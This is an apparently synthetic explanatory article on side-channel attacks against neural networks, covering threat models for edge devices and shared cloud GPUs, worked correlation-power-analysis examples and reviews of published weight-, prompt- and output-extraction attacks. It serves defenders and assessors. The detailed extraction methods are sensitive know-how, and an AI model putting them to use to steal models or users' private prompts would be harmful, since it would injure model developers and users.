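# Physical and microarchitectural side channels in machine learning: choosing the threat model for edge devices and shared clouds

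## Two kinds of hardware leakage and what they reveal about a neural network

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power draw or timing, that carries information about a computation. Cryptographers have studied side channels since the 1990s, when they found that the current a smart card draws, or its response time, can reveal its secret key. Neural networks run on the same kinds of chips and also contain secret information. Side channels are present both in the cameras, drones and cars where companies install trained networks and on the rented servers where those networks share a machine with strangers' programs.

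Researchers divide these signals into two families. A physical side channel leaks information through a physical quantity, chiefly power draw or electromagnetic (EM) emission. A microarchitectural side channel leaks information through processor or memory components that the attacker's program shares with the victim's, and the attacker usually observes the leak as a difference in timing. Security writers tend to associate physical side channels with edge devices, which run models outside the data centre and often in a customer's hands, and microarchitectural side channels with clouds that serve many customers on one machine. Anyone writing a threat model (a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what that attacker can reach, run, observe and know) will meet this association early, but how far it holds depends on what each kind of signal contains and who can pick it up.

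### What a network computes, and what an attacker would want from it

A neural network is a chain of layers, and inference, the running of a trained network on new data, consists mostly of multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored weights learned in training, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple activation function to the next layer. With three inputs and three weights, one such sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, plus a stored offset. The processor may compute this sum one product at a time, briefly holding w₁x₁, then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and so on. Much of the physical leakage comes from these partial sums. Layers for image recognition slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture, but software libraries commonly rearrange that work into one large matrix multiplication also, as Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas explain in *Cache Telepathy* (2018).

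Four things in this process are worth stealing: the architecture, the weights, the inputs and the outputs.

The architecture is the number, type, size and order of the layers. Finding a good one is expensive because engineers have to train each candidate design before they can judge it. Yan and colleagues note that knowing the architecture also helps with other attacks, since those that reconstruct weights from a model's answers, or test whether a record was in the training data, start from a known architecture. However, the architecture is often not secret. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) assume their attacker already knows it, on the grounds that many designs are public or easy to infer.

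A model's weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing time and expertise. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for stealing them. A thief wants to use the model without paying for it, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants a private copy for preparing something else, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the original model err. The secret weights can be a small fraction of the total. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly fine-tune an open model with low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small subset of the weights. An attacker who can identify and download the open model needs to extract only that subset.

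Inputs belong to a different victim, usually the person using the system. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, gives the examples of faces on surveillance cameras, medical images and chatbot prompts. It sorts attacks by whether they target inputs, architecture or parameters (weights and offsets). With language models, outputs have also become a target, because the replies can be as private as the questions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) treats both the generated text and the user's prompt as secret. The difference in victims matters for a threat model because the owner of a smart camera may well be the person trying to copy its weights, but doesn't need a side channel to see what the camera sees.

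Researchers use three labels for what an attacker knows at the start, but they define them differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, counts complete knowledge of the architecture and weights as white-box in an April 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group, SIGARCH. An attacker who knows the architecture and every weight but has never seen the training data is therefore white-box by Rakin's definition and grey-box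 by NIST's. Yan and colleagues also note that a well-known "black-box" extraction attack assumes the attacker already knows the architecture. Listing what the attacker knows is safer than relying on the label.

### Physical leakage follows the values

A chip stores and changes numbers by switching transistors, which takes current. In *Introduction to differential power analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) explain that power consumption varies with the activity of individual transistors, so measuring it reveals information about both the operations and the data. The current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a probe or antenna can pick up. *Guess My Weight* (2026) applies the same principle to neural networks, where the data include the weights.

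To infer a value from a power measurement, the attacker needs a model of how power depends on the value. Two simple models dominate the literature. In the Hamming-weight model, leakage is proportional to the number of ones in the value's binary form. In the Hamming-distance model, it is proportional to the number of bits that flip when a new value replaces an old one.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input the attacker knows, and the attacker has narrowed the weight down to 3 or 4. With an input of 5, the product is either 15 (1111 in binary) or 20 (10100), so the Hamming-weight model predicts a signal of four or two. With an input of 7, the products are 21 (10101) and 28 (11100), which both have three ones, so the attacker cannot tell them apart. In correlation analysis, the attacker therefore collects many traces, each a recording of the signal over time, and picks the candidate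 whose predictions best fit the whole set. With one weight settled, the attacker can compute the next partial sum and move on to the next weight, though a wrong choice affects every later step. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same method to test guesses about a secret input.

The weights are still hard to read. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many multiplications at once, so the signals add together. Computers also round their results, and Qaiss and colleagues show that two neighbouring candidates for a weight often produce the same rounded partial sum. If they do so for every input, an attacker could not tell them apart even with a perfect measurement of those sums.

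Physical traces can expose a network's architecture as well as the numbers inside it. A layer that repeats the same multiplication pattern thousands of times looks different in a trace from the short activation step that follows it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes how an attacker can find layer boundaries by inspecting a single trace.

### Microarchitectural leakage follows the addresses

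A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor. Programs on the same chip often share one, and one program's use of it changes how fast another can read data. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Timing Attacks and Countermeasures on Contemporary Hardware* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) describes the general effect as exposing hidden hardware state through timing. An attacker might fill part of the cache with data, wait, and then time how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means another program has used the same part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out.

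In this way the attacker learns which addresses the victim used, when, and for how long, but not what those addresses contain. This severely limits what the attacker can learn about a neural network, because a dense matrix multiplication (one that skips nothing) reads every weight whatever its value, in an order that the library fixes in advance. Two networks with identical layer sizes but entirely different weights should therefore leave nearly the same cache trace.

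The trace varies with the matrix sizes, so an attacker can use it to reconstruct much of an architecture without seeing any weights. Libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, and the block size is public or easy to work out. If a block has P rows and the matrix has m, the program makes m/P passes, rounded up. Yan and colleagues count the passes and time the smaller ones at the end to estimate m. The number of matrix multiplications indicates the number of layers, and the matrix dimensions give the layer sizes. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example: if each filter unrolls into 576 numbers and the layer takes in 64 channels, each channel accounts for nine of them, so the filter is a 3×3 grid.

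Microarchitectural side channels can reveal a network's weights as well as its architecture when the program's memory accesses depend on secret values, as they do in parts of real systems. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) found that common activation functions call an exponential routine that takes different paths through its code for different inputs. An attacker can adjust the network's input until the routine switches path. At that point the weighted sum must equal a known threshold, which gives an equation for the unknown weights. Their attacker controls the operating system, a much stronger position than that of a neighbouring customer. They note that most earlier cache and timing work recovered architecture but not precise weights.

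Text is a more awkward exception to the "addresses, not values" rule, which holds fairly well for weights in dense layers. A language model looks up each word or word fragment in a table, so the address it reads depends on the word and can reveal a user's text. The trade-press report *Spill The Beans Leans on Cache Side-Channel Attacks to Leak Secrets* describes how Andrew Adiletta and Berk Sunar used cache side channels to recover secrets from conversations with language models. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the outputs of locally run models from cache traces.

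*Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) defines a passive side-channel attack as one in which the attacker only observes what leaks while the device computes. An active fault attack disturbs the device, for example through its clock or supply voltage, and exploits the resulting errors. *SNIFF* (2020) uses such errors to reverse-engineer a neural network.

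### The usual pairing and two claims about weights

Rakin's post gives the usual pairing of side channels with platforms. Physical side channels are the dominant threat on edge and embedded devices, while attackers favour microarchitectural ones in clouds that share resources and let users upload and run their own code.

The pairing of physical attacks with edge devices and microarchitectural attacks with shared clouds is older than attacks on neural networks. Spreitzer and colleagues similarly associated physical attacks with smart cards and software attacks with clouds. The pairing is based on access. Customers can put a probe on a device they own, whereas data-centre operators guard their servers closely, which is why Spielman and colleagues consider physical attacks less relevant there. But this security doesn't keep out the operators themselves. Spreitzer and colleagues make an exception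 for a malicious cloud provider, and Horváth and colleagues count cloud providers among those with physical proximity to the hardware. Edge devices can also be exposed to software attacks, since a phone that installs apps from strangers runs their code. The pairing is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about who has which kind of access, to be checked against the particular deployment.

Rakin also claims that for models with billions of weights, no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably recover model parameter information". Qaiss and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about physical attacks. They report that earlier attacks recovered a few weights, typically from shallow layers of small models, and that exact recovery of a whole network under realistic conditions remains an open problem. The fine-tuning argument in *Kraken* limits what a defender can conclude from this,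 because a model's total size is a poor measure of the attacker's workload when most of the weights are already public.

Rakin's other claim is that attackers do not need the exact weights and should realistically aim for functional equivalence, a copy that behaves like the original. Here the definition needs care. Jagielski and colleagues rank four goals:

- Exact extraction reproduces the architecture and every weight.
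- Functionally equivalent extraction produces a copy g that matches the original f on every possible input, so that g(x) = f(x) for all x.
- Fidelity extraction maximises agreement, mistakes included, on inputs from some chosen distribution.
- Task-accuracy extraction asks only that the copy do the job as well as the original, whether or not the two make the same mistakes.

An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot recover the exact weights of many networks. If a neuron uses the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, one can double all the weights and the offset going into it and halve the weights coming out without changing the network's behaviour. Queries therefore cannot distinguish the two versions, but a physical trace might, because the partial sums inside the neuron differ.

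Rakin calls functional equivalence "a modest objective", while Jagielski and colleagues call it the hardest goal attainable from inputs and outputs alone, and prove that some networks require a number of queries exponential in their width. They disagree mostly because they define the term differently. Rakin requires equal outputs only on the inputs that interest the attacker, which is close to what Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity. He proposes using side channels to learn coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs, their numerical precision or how many are zero, and then using those facts to help train a copy. He concedes that this training may need part of the original training data, which an attacker may not have.

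Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering an approximate model takes far fewer traces than recovering an exact one, which lends the claim some support. However, they judge success largely by accuracy on ordinary test images, the least demanding of the four goals. A copy can pass that test and still differ from the original on the unusual inputs that matter to someone preparing an attack.

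## Listing what the attacker can reach, run and observe

A threat model for a neural network's hardware can start from two questions about the attacker:

- Can the attacker own, touch or come near the hardware?
- Can the attacker run code on hardware that the victim shares?

An attacker who can get near the hardware may be able to use physical side channels, and one who can run code on it may be able to use microarchitectural ones. The table sorts seven common deployments by whether the attacker has each kind of access. Each entry names the attacker in brackets, because different people have different access to the same device. An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a service without running their own programs on its machines.

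| | Cannot run code on shared hardware | Can run code on shared hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Can own, touch or come near it | Purchased camera (its buyer); public kiosk (a visitor) | Phone with third-party apps (someone who holds it unlocked) |
| Cannot get near it | Service reached only by API (a customer); locked private server (an outsider) | Phone with third-party apps (the maker of an installed app); fractional cloud GPU (another tenant); whole rented GPU in a shared server (another tenant) |

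The phone appears twice because an app's maker can run code on it from anywhere, while a thief may hold the phone and also be able to install an app. Spreitzer and colleagues point out that attackers who need the device in hand can target only a few, but a malicious app can reach millions of users. A locked server moves to the top row if the attacker is a technician with a key. People who handle a device at work are easy to overlook, such as the hospital employee in Horváth and colleagues' example, who fixes an EM probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its neural network.

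A threat model also needs to record the attacker's distance, time and equipment, because the two questions put the camera and the kiosk in the same cell. The camera's buyer can open the case at home and take measurements for months, while a visitor to the kiosk has a few minutes in front of a closed cabinet.

An attacker who can neither reach the hardware nor run code on it can still learn something. Horváth and colleagues list studies that inferred a neural network's properties from the time it took to answer a query. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that malicious tenants can reconstruct private prompts when a language-model service shares its key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that save the model from processing the same text again. For attackers who can only watch network traffic, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* cites Whisper Leak, an attack that infers a prompt's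 topic from the size and timing of encrypted packets. A threat model therefore needs separate entries for queries and network traffic.

An attacker who can't get near the hardware may still be able to exploit physical leakage, because many chips contain sensors that software can read. Spreitzer and colleagues describe an attack that inferred a phone user's location from power readings that the operating system made available to apps. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a similar attack on cloud FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure. The attack used power leakage to steal a neural network's inputs remotely.

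### The capability sheet

Once the two questions have narrowed the possibilities, the assessor can fill in a sheet for each attacker and compare it with the assumptions behind a published attack. The last two columns show what is usual for each family of side channels, but some attacks differ.

| Capability | What to write down | Physical | Microarchitectural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or possession | How close the attacker gets, and whether they can open the case | Required, unless software can read a suitable sensor | Not needed |
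| Code on shared hardware | What the attacker can run, and which components both programs use | Not needed with a probe | Required |
| Privileges | Ordinary user, administrator or control of the operating system | Not needed with a probe | Varies: some attacks need none, others need control of the operating system |
| Counters or power sensors | Which built-in measurements the attacker's software can read | Can take the place of a probe | Not needed if a good timer is available |
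| Known or chosen inputs | Whether the attacker merely sees the network's inputs or can pick them | Known inputs required to recover weights; some attacks need chosen ones | Varies with the target |
| Reference device | Whether the attacker has a copy to practise on, and how similar it is | Required for attacks that learn from labelled traces | Not always needed, but useful for calibration |
| Knowledge of the architecture | What the attacker knows about the layers, and how | Required to recover weights, though the attacker may extract it first | Not needed when the architecture is the target |
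| Repeated observations | How many runs the attacker can record on the victim's device | From one to millions | From one to many |
| Time and equipment | How long the attack takes and what it needs | Measuring equipment required, unless software reads a sensor | No special equipment, but time on the shared machine |

The threat model should give the attacker's distance in centimetres, because "near field" and "far field" can mislead. Engineers often put the boundary between them at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the radiating source and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues applied this formula to an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of about 12 cm, the far field starts roughly 1 cm from the chip. They caution that other parts of the card may also radiate, which would move the boundary. Their antenna stood 25 cm away in some experiments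 and 100 cm away, behind glass, in others. Under the formula, any distance from 2 cm to 100 cm counts as far field, but the difference matters greatly to a kiosk's owner.

An attack said to need only "physical proximity" may also require opening the device. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* describes an attacker who needs only to be close to the target, but in the experiments the probe sat on the underside of a bare Raspberry Pi 5 circuit board, directly opposite the processor. With a finished product, an attacker would probably have to open the case. Even an attacker who has the device may not be able to get a usable power trace. Spreitzer and colleagues note that the supply lines in modern smartphones are hard to reach without permanent modification, which is one reason attackers often measure EM emission instead.

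The threat model should list the number of observations separately for the reference device and the victim's device. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* used 84,524 labelled traces to train a classifier for 50 words. An attacker could collect these on their own device, and would then need only one trace from the victim's device for each word to be identified. Correlation attacks on weights need many traces from the victim's device, since that is where the secret weights are. To test for weight leakage at 100 cm, Horvath and colleagues recorded two million traces by repeating each of 4,000 inputs 500 times. An attacker who only observes a device in ordinary use will rarely see the same input 500 times, so a count like this also implies some control over the inputs.

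An attacker targeting a network's inputs may be able to observe each input only once. Horváth and colleagues point out that a surveillance camera in a natural setting never records exactly the same frame twice.

The equipment depends on the distance from the chip. At close range, Horvath and colleagues used an oscilloscope that took 20 billion samples a second. For the distant measurements, they tuned a software-defined radio to the graphics card's clock frequency, so four million samples a second were enough. However, the distant attack needed far more traces and produced weaker results.

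*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a microarchitectural attacker. The attacker rents one GPU in a server while the victim runs a language model on another. The attacker times reads from a buffer in the server's main memory and uses the delays to estimate the length of the model's replies. The attacker has the ordinary ability to run GPU programs, allocate memory and read the GPU's timer, but has no administrator rights and no access to hardware counters, the physical machine or the victim's API. Both GPUs must use the same memory controller, the component that handles requests to main memory.

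The threat model still leaves one row partly blank. Song and colleagues converted durations into reply lengths by training a model on one run of the victim's software and applying it to a fresh run. That training needs replies of known length, which an attacker without access to the victim's outputs would have to get elsewhere, most obviously by running a copy of the victim's model on similar hardware. A sheet for this attack should therefore list a reference system.

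### How assumptions vary between physical attacks

Horváth and colleagues' taxonomy of physical attacks separates the capabilities all attackers are assumed to have from those needed for a particular goal. The generic capabilities are physical proximity to an unprotected device, the ability to collect and analyse power and EM traces, and a reference device identical to the target. Whether the device is protected depends on the defender, so an assessment of a product with shielding or other countermeasures should list them separately from the attacker's capabilities, because results from unprotected devices may not carry over.

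They then classified 27 published attacks by the additional knowledge each one assumed. The counts below come from that classification and include one attack twice because it targets both weights and inputs.

| Target | Additional knowledge in the taxonomy | What the attacks assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture alone | Sizes and values of the inputs | 7 of 12 assumed the attacker knew the inputs |
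| Weights, with or without the architecture | Inputs, architecture and the design of the hardware | All 11 assumed known inputs; 7 assumed a known architecture and 4 recovered it first; 2 assumed knowledge of the hardware design |
| Inputs | Input sizes, architecture and weights | 5 attacks used 4 different combinations |

Some of this variation is legitimate, since correlation analysis needs both the inputs and the architecture, and any attack that uses it to recover weights must obtain both. But two papers that report "recovering weights" may rest on very different assumptions about the attacker. Horváth and colleagues conclude that researchers make strong assumptions about attackers and rarely examine those assumptions critically.

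They also show how a seemingly minor assumption can make an attack fail. All the architecture attacks they reviewed assumed that the filters in image-recognition layers were square. When they recorded a 1×4 filter and a 2×2 filter on an FPGA board, the two traces looked very similar, so an attacker who expects only squares could mistake the 1×4 filter for the 2×2 one and reconstruct the wrong network. A slight difference in timing separates the two, but to use it the attacker must have considered both shapes and recorded a pattern for each.

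An attacker with a less ambitious goal can succeed with less knowledge. In another experiment, Horváth and colleagues trained a classifier on EM traces from a network that reads handwritten digits. Without any information about the network's architecture or weights, the classifier identified the digit 88.6% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. It did not recover the picture, but for some victims revealing the digit would be enough of a breach, so a threat model should state how much of an input the attacker wants.

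Papers from before and after the taxonomy also differ on what the attacker knows at the start, even when they describe similar attackers. In *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) assume a "black-box" attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the weights but can query the device and see its outputs. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) uses "black-box" to describe the chip. Its attacker doesn't know the chip's internal design or instruction set, but does know the network's hyperparameters, the settings that define its architecture. The attacker in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) starts with no information about the network and still aims to make an identical copy. By Horváth and colleagues' reasoning, that attacker would have to recover the architecture before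 the weights. Keeping the architecture secret might therefore give a defender some protection against the attacker in *No TPU Left Behind*, who is assumed to know it, but the defender can't rely on secrecy alone to stop an attacker who can extract the architecture from traces.

### Common mistakes in stating assumptions

"Co-located" is incomplete without a level of sharing. NVIDIA GPUs offer several, and each exposes different components:

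- Under time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. *Berth* (2026) measured a default turn of about 2 milliseconds. Computations from different programs never run at the same moment, though *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) notes that one program's data transfers may overlap with another's work.
- Under the Multi-Process Service (MPS), programs run at the same time on different portions of the GPU's computing units but share its memory and its L2 cache, the larger cache that serves the whole chip. One program's fatal error also stops the others, and for this reason *Taming GPU Underutilization* considers MPS unsuitable for separate users.
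- Under Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the hardware divides one GPU into as many as seven instances. *Flex-MIG* (2025) describes each as having its own computing units, L2 cache and memory. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) models a cloud that rents such instances to different customers.
- Tenants with a whole GPU each share none of these components, but their GPUs may still use the same server memory.

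An attack that monitors the L2 cache might therefore work under MPS and fail under MIG. Even "on the same server" can be too vague, because an attack may also require the two GPUs to share a memory controller. Song and colleagues ran their attack on a server with two processor sockets. The victim's activity lengthened the attacker's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds when both GPUs used the same memory controller, but changed them by less than one nanosecond when the GPUs used different controllers. The sheet should also record how the attacker came to be on that hardware, since cloud customers do not normally choose their neighbours.

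The term "remote" causes a different confusion. Spreitzer and colleagues define a remote attacker as one who relies only on running software on the target, including through an app or a website, so a malicious game on a phone counts as remote even though the phone is an edge device. Mohammadi and colleagues also use "remote" for attacks through software, but they associate it mainly with shared clouds. That association could easily lead readers to overlook software attacks on edge devices, such as the one in *Shape and Substance* (2026). Its attacker infers properties of the private inputs to a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, by watching shared hardware while the model runs locally. The paper describes the leakage as both "physical" and "microarchitectural", which makes the labels even less dependable. Descriptions such as "runs an app on the same phone" and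 "sends queries over the internet" are longer than "remote" but distinguish the attackers more clearly.

Experimental conveniences are harder to spot because papers often describe them in the set-up and not in the threat model. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, the researchers modified the software to send an electrical signal marking the start of the calculation they wanted to record. They also fixed the processor's clock speed and used prompts that always produced the target word in the same position. The paper states that an attacker would not have the signal and suggests finding the right moment by matching patterns in the trace. This is reasonable, but the reported results come from traces that the researchers cut using the signal. A defender should not assume that the attacker needs the signal, or that the attack would work equally well without it.

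The distant attack on the RTX 4090 relied on a more convenient assumption. Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one of the three matrices they tested and slightly lower in the other two. This is good evidence that the card leaks information about its weights at 100 cm, but the attack does not let a passer-by copy a model. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leakage is not yet practical.

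Researchers may also choose the reference device for convenience. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) criticize much research for using the same device both to learn how the hardware leaks and to carry out the attack. Real attackers would learn on one device and attack another, and no two are exactly alike. Their experiments show that ignoring this difference can easily overstate an attack's efficiency by a factor of ten. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) describes the same problem with phone sensors, where a method developed on a few handsets can fail on another whose body vibrates at different frequencies. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* describes separate reference and victim devices, but the researchers trained and tested their classifier on different parts of a single collection of traces, so its accuracy on a different Raspberry Pi may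 well be lower.

Copying a threat model from a paper on different hardware can mean assuming capabilities that the attacker would not have. Horvath and colleagues ran their near-field experiments on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer whose chip has no metal cover, so they could place a probe directly above it. On a consumer card such as the RTX 4090, an attacker would first have to remove the heatsink and then keep the chip from overheating and shutting down.

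Changing the model can alter the threat as much as changing the chip. On the Jetson, Horvath and colleagues isolated single weights in an image-recognition network by setting some of the inputs to zero. A language model's user cannot do this, because the user chooses words and the model converts each one into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. Horvath and colleagues conclude that such chosen-input attacks will not work on language models, and that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the GPU. An assessor who copied "attacker chooses the inputs" from the image-recognition experiment would therefore overestimate what a language model's user can achieve by choosing the text.

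## Edge devices: recovering model weights from power and electromagnetic traces

Researchers with the same physical access as a device's buyer have recovered weights from microcontrollers and from the small GPUs in NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which run neural networks in embedded products. Every weight-recovery attack that Horváth and colleagues reviewed matched measured traces against predicted ones, the principle behind correlation analysis. Most of what these attacks assume follows from what this method requires, and the effort it takes limits how much of a network an attacker can copy.

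### How correlation analysis finds a weight

Cryptographers developed correlation analysis to recover cipher keys. The lecture *Power Analysis Attacks* (Nagpal, 2024), given at Graz University of Technology, explains that the method saves effort by testing one small piece of the secret at a time. A 16-byte key for the AES cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but testing each byte separately takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

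The partial sums of a convolution allow the same trick. After the chip multiplies weight wⱼ by input xⱼ and adds the product, the running sum is

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

If the attacker knows the previous sum and the current input, only the weight wⱼ is unknown. A 3×3 filter with 8-bit weights then takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. An attacker who could see only the finished sum would have to guess all nine weights together, from 2⁷² combinations.

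The best way to predict leakage from a sum depends on the chip. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) explains that a microcontroller resets its data bus, the wires that carry values to and from memory, to zeros before each instruction. The number of wires that change then equals the number of ones in the new value, so the Hamming-weight model fits. A register that holds a running sum goes straight from the old sum to the new one, so it suits the Hamming-distance model, which counts the bits that differ between them.

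Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker feeds in 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 9, 15 and 21. If the chip leaks exactly the number of ones in each product, without any noise, the attacker reads 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3. To score a candidate weight, the attacker compares its predictions p with the readings t using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

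Here p̄ and t̄ are the averages. The result is 1 if the predictions and readings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Candidate weight | Predicted ones for inputs 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 3, 3, 2, 5, 4 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |

Candidate 11 predicts too many ones for four of the five inputs but still scores 0.93, because correlation ignores a constant offset and a change of scale. Attackers need this tolerance because an oscilloscope measures volts, and they don't know how many volts correspond to one bit. But it also means that wrong candidates can score very close to the right one. If noise changed the third reading from 2 to 1, candidate 11 would correlate at 1 and the true weight at 0.93. Attackers therefore collect many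 traces to average out the errors.

However, no number of traces would separate 3 from 6 in this example. Doubling a whole number adds a zero to the end of its binary form and leaves the number of ones unchanged, so 3, 6 and 12 predict the same leakage for every input. Horváth and colleagues note that such ties make convolutions harder to attack, and that predicting leakage from the Hamming distance between successive partial sums can give better results. If the register already holds 5 when each product arrives, the true weight's products flip 3, 3, 3, 2 and 5 bits. The predictions for candidate 6 then correlate with the readings at 0.17, and those for candidate 12 at 0.87.

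### How many traces the attacker needs

The standard estimate of the number of traces rests on a result in statistics called Fisher's transformation. It converts a correlation r into ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], a quantity whose random error has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3) when the attacker has n traces. For the right candidate, with true correlation ρ, to stand out from an unrelated wrong one, the gap between their transformed correlations must exceed the combined error. This gives

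n ≈ 3 + 8q² / (ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)])²

where q sets the confidence level and is about 3.72 for 99.99%. When ρ is small, the formula simplifies to roughly 28/ρ², so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces. A correlation of 0.1 calls for about 2,750 traces and one of 0.01 for about 277,000.

Measurements on neural networks suggest that this estimate is too optimistic. When Batina and colleagues attacked an image-recognition network, they needed about 50,000 traces at a correlation of roughly 0.1. At 0.34 they needed about 10,000, while the formula gives 224. This is probably because the formula treats wrong candidates as unrelated to the right one, whereas neighbouring weights produce similar products. For weak signals, the number of traces grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − c), where c is the correlation between the two candidates' predictions. Ruling out candidate 11 in the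 toy example, with c = 0.93, would take about 15 times as many traces as ruling out an unrelated candidate. An assessor who uses the textbook formula to decide how many traces a device can safely expose will err on the side of caution, but using it to predict when an attack will succeed may give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Microcontrollers: the first full attacks

Batina and colleagues worked on two microcontrollers of the kind found in wearables and smart-home devices, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. These chips do one multiplication at a time, which makes their traces comparatively easy to read. The researchers opened the chip packages to get a stronger signal, placed a near-field EM probe over the chips and fed in random inputs.

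They assumed that the attacker didn't know the architecture and would extract it from the same traces. Each neuron appears as a row of multiplications followed by an activation function, so they could count neurons by eye. The duration of the activation revealed its type. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average and softmax, which involves exponentials, about 814. The boundaries between layers were harder to see. To find them, they tried recovering a neuron's weights assuming first that it belonged to the current layer, and then that it belonged to the next. The wrong assumption puts the wrong inputs into the calculation, which lowers the correlation.

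The copied networks performed almost as well as the originals. A network for recognising handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, scored 98.16%, and its copy scored 98.15%. A small network that sorts colour photographs into ten classes scored 78.47%, and its copy scored 78.11%. The recovered weights don't have to be exact to achieve these results. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, which Batina and colleagues count as a success because the error is so small. In a later survey of such attacks, *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful, which contradicts the original account.

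Larger networks may be much more sensitive to small errors, since a wrong weight in one layer distorts the calculated inputs to the next. Horváth and colleagues simulated imperfect extraction by adding random noise to the weights of several image-recognition networks. For MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the correlation between the original and noisy weights had to exceed 0.9994 to keep accuracy above 77.8%. They estimated that the best extraction possible at the time would reach a correlation of 0.9975. DenseNet-121 tolerated more noise than MobileNet despite having over four times as many layers, so depth alone doesn't determine how sensitive a copy is to errors. The simulation applies to attacks that recover approximate weights. If the weights are 8-bit integers and the attacker identifies each one exactly, no error passes to the next layer.

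### BarraCUDA: weights from Jetson GPUs

The signal from a GPU combines many parallel threads of calculation, and their timing shifts from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, running the early layers of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image-recognition network.

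Their attacker is strong, though a determined buyer of the device could meet most of the requirements:

- The attacker has full physical access, including the freedom to open the device and place probes inside it.
- The attacker knows the network's architecture or has already extracted it by other means.
- The attacker has a reference device with identical hardware.
- The attacker can observe the device processing many known inputs and, if the weights are 8-bit integers (INT8), can choose those inputs. Weights stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) don't require chosen inputs.

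The attacker uses the reference device to learn which partial sums the GPU computes, in what order, and when. NVIDIA's software is proprietary, so Horvath and colleagues disassembled the GPU programs it produced to find the partial sums. They then ran the same network on the reference device with weights they had set themselves, and used a leakage test to find when each weight affected the signal. A trace of the first FP16 layer contained 400,000 samples, but after this preparation they had to test each candidate weight against only 32 of them.

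The researchers removed the heatsinks from both boards and cooled the chips with an external fan. The probe picked up usable signals without touching the processor, when placed between capacitors, small components that help stabilise the power supply. On the Jetson Nano, this location worked as well as the best spot on the chip and was easier to find. Covering only the processor may therefore not be enough to prevent the attack.

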